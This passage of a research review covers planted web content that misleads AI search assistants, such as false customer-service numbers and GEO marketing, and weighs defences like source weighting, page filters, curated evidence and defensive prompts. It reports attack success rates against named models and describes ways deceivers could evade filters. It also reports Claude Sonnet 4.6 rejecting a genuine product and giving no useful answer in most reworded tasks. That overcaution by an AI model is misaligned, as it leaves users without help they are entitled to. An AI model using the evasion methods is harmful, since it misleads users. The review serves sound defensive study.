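Blocking lowered a grading model's average score for the reports only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the abstract says that it "degrades the quality of generated reports". The agent read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, because it didn't search for replacements. Zhang and colleagues warn that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, so the true loss of quality could be larger. For example, a report on cancelling Comcast might read just as smoothly without customers' accounts of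 what worked for them.

The benefit is also limited to the sites on the list. Liu and colleagues found that AI search tools differ in which sites they cite most often, and that most of those sites let ordinary people publish. Guerra and colleagues planted pages on their own websites. A list of eight large platforms would probably miss the small travel forum where a stranger posted the false Aldermere number.

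A finer method is to have a second model judge each snippet before the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would increase model calls by 7–11% if it covered only user-generated content, and by 33–61% if it covered every page. They didn't measure how much planted text it would catch. The method may work, since the models that Zhu and colleagues tested could identify misleading documents when checking them was their only task.

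### Estimating which sources are reliable

Instead of blocking whole sites, a system could learn which sources tend to be right. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this without human fact-checkers. They generate test questions from the sources' own documents and have a model answer each question from one source at a time. At first every source gets one vote, and the most common answer counts as correct. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match, leaving out questions on which it has nothing relevant. Each source then gets a new weight:

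weight = number of sources × reliability − 1

The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. When a user asks a question, it consults only the most reliable sources with relevant material and adds up their weights.

Suppose five websites answer ten test questions. Three honest sites answer all ten correctly. A scammer owns the other two, which both answer five correctly and give the same false answer to each of the other five. The honest sites win every vote, so each gets a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4. The scammer's sites win half, so each gets 5 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Later, only one honest site has Aldermere's number, and both of the scammer's sites give the same false one. A simple count would choose the false number by two votes to one, but the weighted vote chooses the real one by 4 to 3.

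The method would fail if the scammer owned three of the five sites. The false answers would win five of the ten votes, so the scammer's sites would get the weight of 4 and the honest ones 1.5. Repeating the vote wouldn't help, because the method relies only on agreement.

Hwang and colleagues report that their system consistently beat ordinary retrieval and simple majority voting, but most of their tests used simulated sources that each had a fixed chance of being right. A real scammer could answer every harmless question correctly and lie only about the phone number. Rating a whole forum as one source also lets the false post benefit from the forum's good record, while a new account rated separately has no record to judge.

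### Screening pages before the model reads them

*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google, tested a filter that gives each page its own risk score. The score depends on how well the page matches the question, whether it shows signs of search spam, such as a title stuffed with keywords or copied text, and whether it contains wording that looks like an instruction to a model. The filter withholds pages that score above a threshold and moves the next result up.

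The test used 300 questions about scientific claims and four kinds of crafted page, which gave 1,200 cases for each of three search methods. The crafted page reached the top ten in 85–94% of cases without the filter and 14–16% with it. The filter also withheld 0.59–0.65% of clean pages, slightly above the 0.5% target.

These results are good, but they are against a method that already rarely works. The crafted pages contained instructions, which models almost always ignored in Chen and colleagues' tests. In a follow-up with 104 of the crafted pages, Zhou and colleagues could not confirm that either of two small models obeyed an instruction, even without the filter. The test therefore can't show that the filter prevented any harm.

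A forum post with a false phone number contains no instruction for the filter to detect, so the filter would have to rely on signs of spam. Used alone, those signs kept out about as many crafted pages as the full filter did, but they lowered a standard score for search quality by 0.11, from an average of 0.47, while the full filter lowered it by about 0.001. The test also used a fixed set of crafted pages, whereas a real deceiver could keep rewriting a page until it passed.

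### Missed fakes and rejected genuine pages

Any filter with a threshold rejects more genuine pages when it is made stricter. Suppose a search system retrieves 10,000 pages, 100 of them planted. The lenient filter below has error rates close to SearchInject's, and the strict filter's rates are invented.

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted pages it catches | 80% | 95% |
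| Share of genuine pages it rejects | 0.6% | 5% |
| Planted pages it misses | 20 | 5 |
| Genuine pages it rejects | 59 | 495 |

The strict filter catches 15 more planted pages but also rejects 436 more genuine ones, so it is worth using only if missing a planted page does at least 29 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine one. That may be true for refund numbers but probably not for restaurant tips, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit all questions.

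When planted pages are rarer, a filter rejects more genuine pages for each planted page it catches. If only ten of the 10,000 pages were planted, the lenient filter would catch eight of them and still reject about 60 genuine pages.

It also matters which genuine pages the filter rejects. If it rejects Aldermere's own contact page, any false number that gets through becomes more dangerous. In the experiment by Yang, Zeng and Li, search agents gave the false answer far more often when they hadn't retrieved the correct passage.

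### Supplying evidence that people have checked

A company can also decide in advance what the model may rely on. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with search and with reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and checked whether the models chose the same rating. They scored the models using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, it combines the share of claims with that rating that the model finds and how often the model is right when it uses that rating. The final score is the average over the six ratings.

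Ordinary models scored only about 0.1–0.3 from memory. Reasoning made little difference, and where it raised scores, it did so by about 0.06. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but the Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search and almost never gave a link.

The researchers then supplied the models with summaries from a database of about 24,000 PolitiFact articles. This raised scores by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. The percentage is high partly because the scores started low. Even GPT-4o with search, which could already find PolitiFact's articles online, gained 0.16.

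This was a very favourable test, though. Every claim had an article in the database, the retrieval program put the right one among the top six 98% of the time, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which a model could copy to get a high score. The study shows that models use a reliable source well when they get one, but not that they can judge raw evidence. DeVerna and colleagues also didn't test breaking news, where no fact-checker has published anything yet.

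Curated sources seem better suited to phone numbers, because these change slowly and companies can confirm their own. Two search specialists told The Washington Post that Google already has databases of vetted business information and should take numbers only from those. One of them, Lily Ray, also argued that Google shouldn't show AI summaries when people search for a company's phone number. These proposals seem sensible, but they are expert opinions rather than test results.

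### Training and instructing the model

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could lead models to prefer it over a claim from a better source, and they tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to assess each source's credibility, with the warning "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." It reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the models' original ranking of sources.

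The second remedy was extra training for one small model, Gemma 3 4B. The researchers kept the original model unchanged and trained a copy to answer as the original did when no table appeared twice:

penalty = 0.2 × (difference from the original's answer, without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from that same answer, with repetition)

The first term preserves the copy's preferences among sources, and the second teaches it to ignore the repeat. The training examples cited newspapers and private people, while the tests used government agencies and social media, so the model couldn't pass by memorizing the source types.

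The best-known results combine this training with an instruction to consider credibility. When a table with no source appeared twice against a government table, the repetition shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 percentage points and the trained model's by 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. But training also weakened the preference for the government table when nothing was repeated, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the competing source was social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3% and the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

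Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that in their simple set-up, deleting the duplicates would also have worked. Deceivers can reword their pages, and it is unknown whether the training helps against reworded copies. A model trained to ignore repetition might also give too little weight to a second source who checked the number independently.

Chen and colleagues tested a defensive prompt that told three models to scrutinise sources, cross-check claims and look for hidden instructions. They also tested the models inside the AI assistant OpenClaw, with nearly default settings. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

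| Model | No defence | Defensive prompt | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

The prompt cut successful attacks on MiniMax by about two thirds but those on Gemini by only about a fifth. Cross-checking may do little good when the planted pages agree with one another. OpenClaw protected two of the models somewhat but made Gemini much easier to fool with forged authority, raising the success rate of those attacks from 27% to 59%. A company therefore can't assume that a defence that works for one model will work for another.

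Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test, but its caution led it to reject the real OpenClaw in most cases. The problem may be narrow, since Claude did not make this mistake in three questions about a similar assistant or eight about ordinary developer tools. When Chen and colleagues changed four of the tasks so that the skill only had to read information, such as flight prices, rather than book anything, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer 75% of the time. These samples are too small to estimate how often Claude rejects genuine products.

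### Looking for planted text

Some older attacks on retrieval systems used garbled text, which a program can detect because a language model assigns it a low probability. Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors of this kind on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 genuine ones. Given one snippet of each type, the best detector would correctly identify the planted one 67.5% of the time and the worst 61.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

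Worse, the planted snippets tended to be more fluent than the genuine ones, so a filter that removed odd-looking text would discard genuine forum posts and keep the advertisement. A filter that removed the more fluent text instead would still get about a third of the pairs wrong, and it would penalise people who write well or who had a chatbot tidy up their post.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for traces of the attack in the finished reports. They found that reports with a planted business were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. They conclude that this kind of check doesn't work, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the clean reports answered different questions and so would differ more. A better baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. Even so, a company checking a live answer has no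 clean version to compare it with, and one added sentence barely changes a long report.

Tang and colleagues point out that checking whether the cited page supports the answer doesn't help either, because the planted page does contain the claim. They recommend looking for coordination between accounts and treating pages from one group as a single source. In their data, 363 pairs of accounts repeatedly published the same titles on two platforms, with a median gap of 32 minutes. Nobody has tested whether an assistant that grouped pages this way would give better answers, and a network of accounts could respond by rewording its titles and spacing out its posts.

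### What companies, forums and regulators have done

After the cruise line scam, Google told The Washington Post it had "taken action" on several of the false numbers and was working on broader improvements. OpenAI said many of the pages with the number seemed to be gone, and that ChatGPT can take time to update after a site removes abusive content. The delay fits the Fudan test, in which Doubao kept citing deleted articles for days. Neither company described a specific change to how it chooses sources for phone numbers or gave figures showing whether false numbers have become rarer.

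Moderators can remove planted text before a model finds it. Some supplement forums on Reddit changed their moderation after an early version of the Cornell Tech study drew attention to the problem, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long planted posts survive there. They recount one failure of moderation on the Chinese Wikipedia, where an editor's hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went undiscovered for over a decade.

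China has acted on the largest scale. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September, regulators had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and taken action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Manipulated answers are among the campaign's targets, since one of its bulletins named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning, according to Tang and colleagues. But the totals are weak evidence about manipulated answers, because the campaign also covers violent content, impersonation and harm to minors, and the totals don't measure what chatbots told people afterwards.

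China also has voluntary standards for the GEO industry. Pentzek (2026) reports in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* that they cover visibility metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation. Vendors who make their money from manipulation have little reason to follow them.

*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a June report in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), found that the trade had continued after the March television exposé, which had made more people aware of it. Vendors had switched from describing their service as making a model recommend a product to describing it as improving the "accuracy" of models' information about a brand.

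Tang and colleagues found that the number of active accounts didn't fall after the broadcast, which is the closest result to an evaluation. However, they could observe only accounts that still existed when they collected the data. If regulators had deleted a thousand accounts over the summer, those accounts would be missing from the earlier months as well, and the drop would be hard to see. To evaluate a crackdown properly, researchers would ask assistants the same buyers' questions before and after it and count the planted pages the assistants cite.

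### Checks a reader can make

Readers can protect themselves with three checks, though nobody has tested how much harm they prevent.

The first check is to open the cited page, look for the claim, and note who wrote the page. In Seo and colleagues' audit, about a quarter of the citations led to a page where the grader couldn't find the claim. For an academic reference, the title should match too, because chatbots sometimes give a working link that leads to the wrong paper. This check fails when the page is a good copy of a company's website, with the right logo and the claim in the right place.

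The second check is to find the organisation's own site or number without the chatbot's help, for instance from a ticket, an invoice, a bank card or an app already on the phone. Asking the chatbot for the official address isn't safe, because chatbots have invented addresses for login pages and linked to cloned shops. Another web search may not be enough either. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, visiting ordinary web pages didn't improve people's answers. The check also takes some persistence. Rivlin, for example, tried the cruise line's app before he turned to Google.

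The third is to ask whether several sources share one origin. In Chen and colleagues' tests, planted pages fooled Gemini 3 Flash more often when they seemed to come from different sources, and people may well make the same mistake. Identical titles, long shared passages and publication within the same hour are warning signs. In Tang and colleagues' bicycle example, a car website and an account in the promotional network shared a 2,630-character passage. Searching for an unusual sentence in quotation marks can reveal exact copies but not reworded ones. For reworded copies, it helps to ask how each author could have known the number, though a scammer can invent a convincing explanation.
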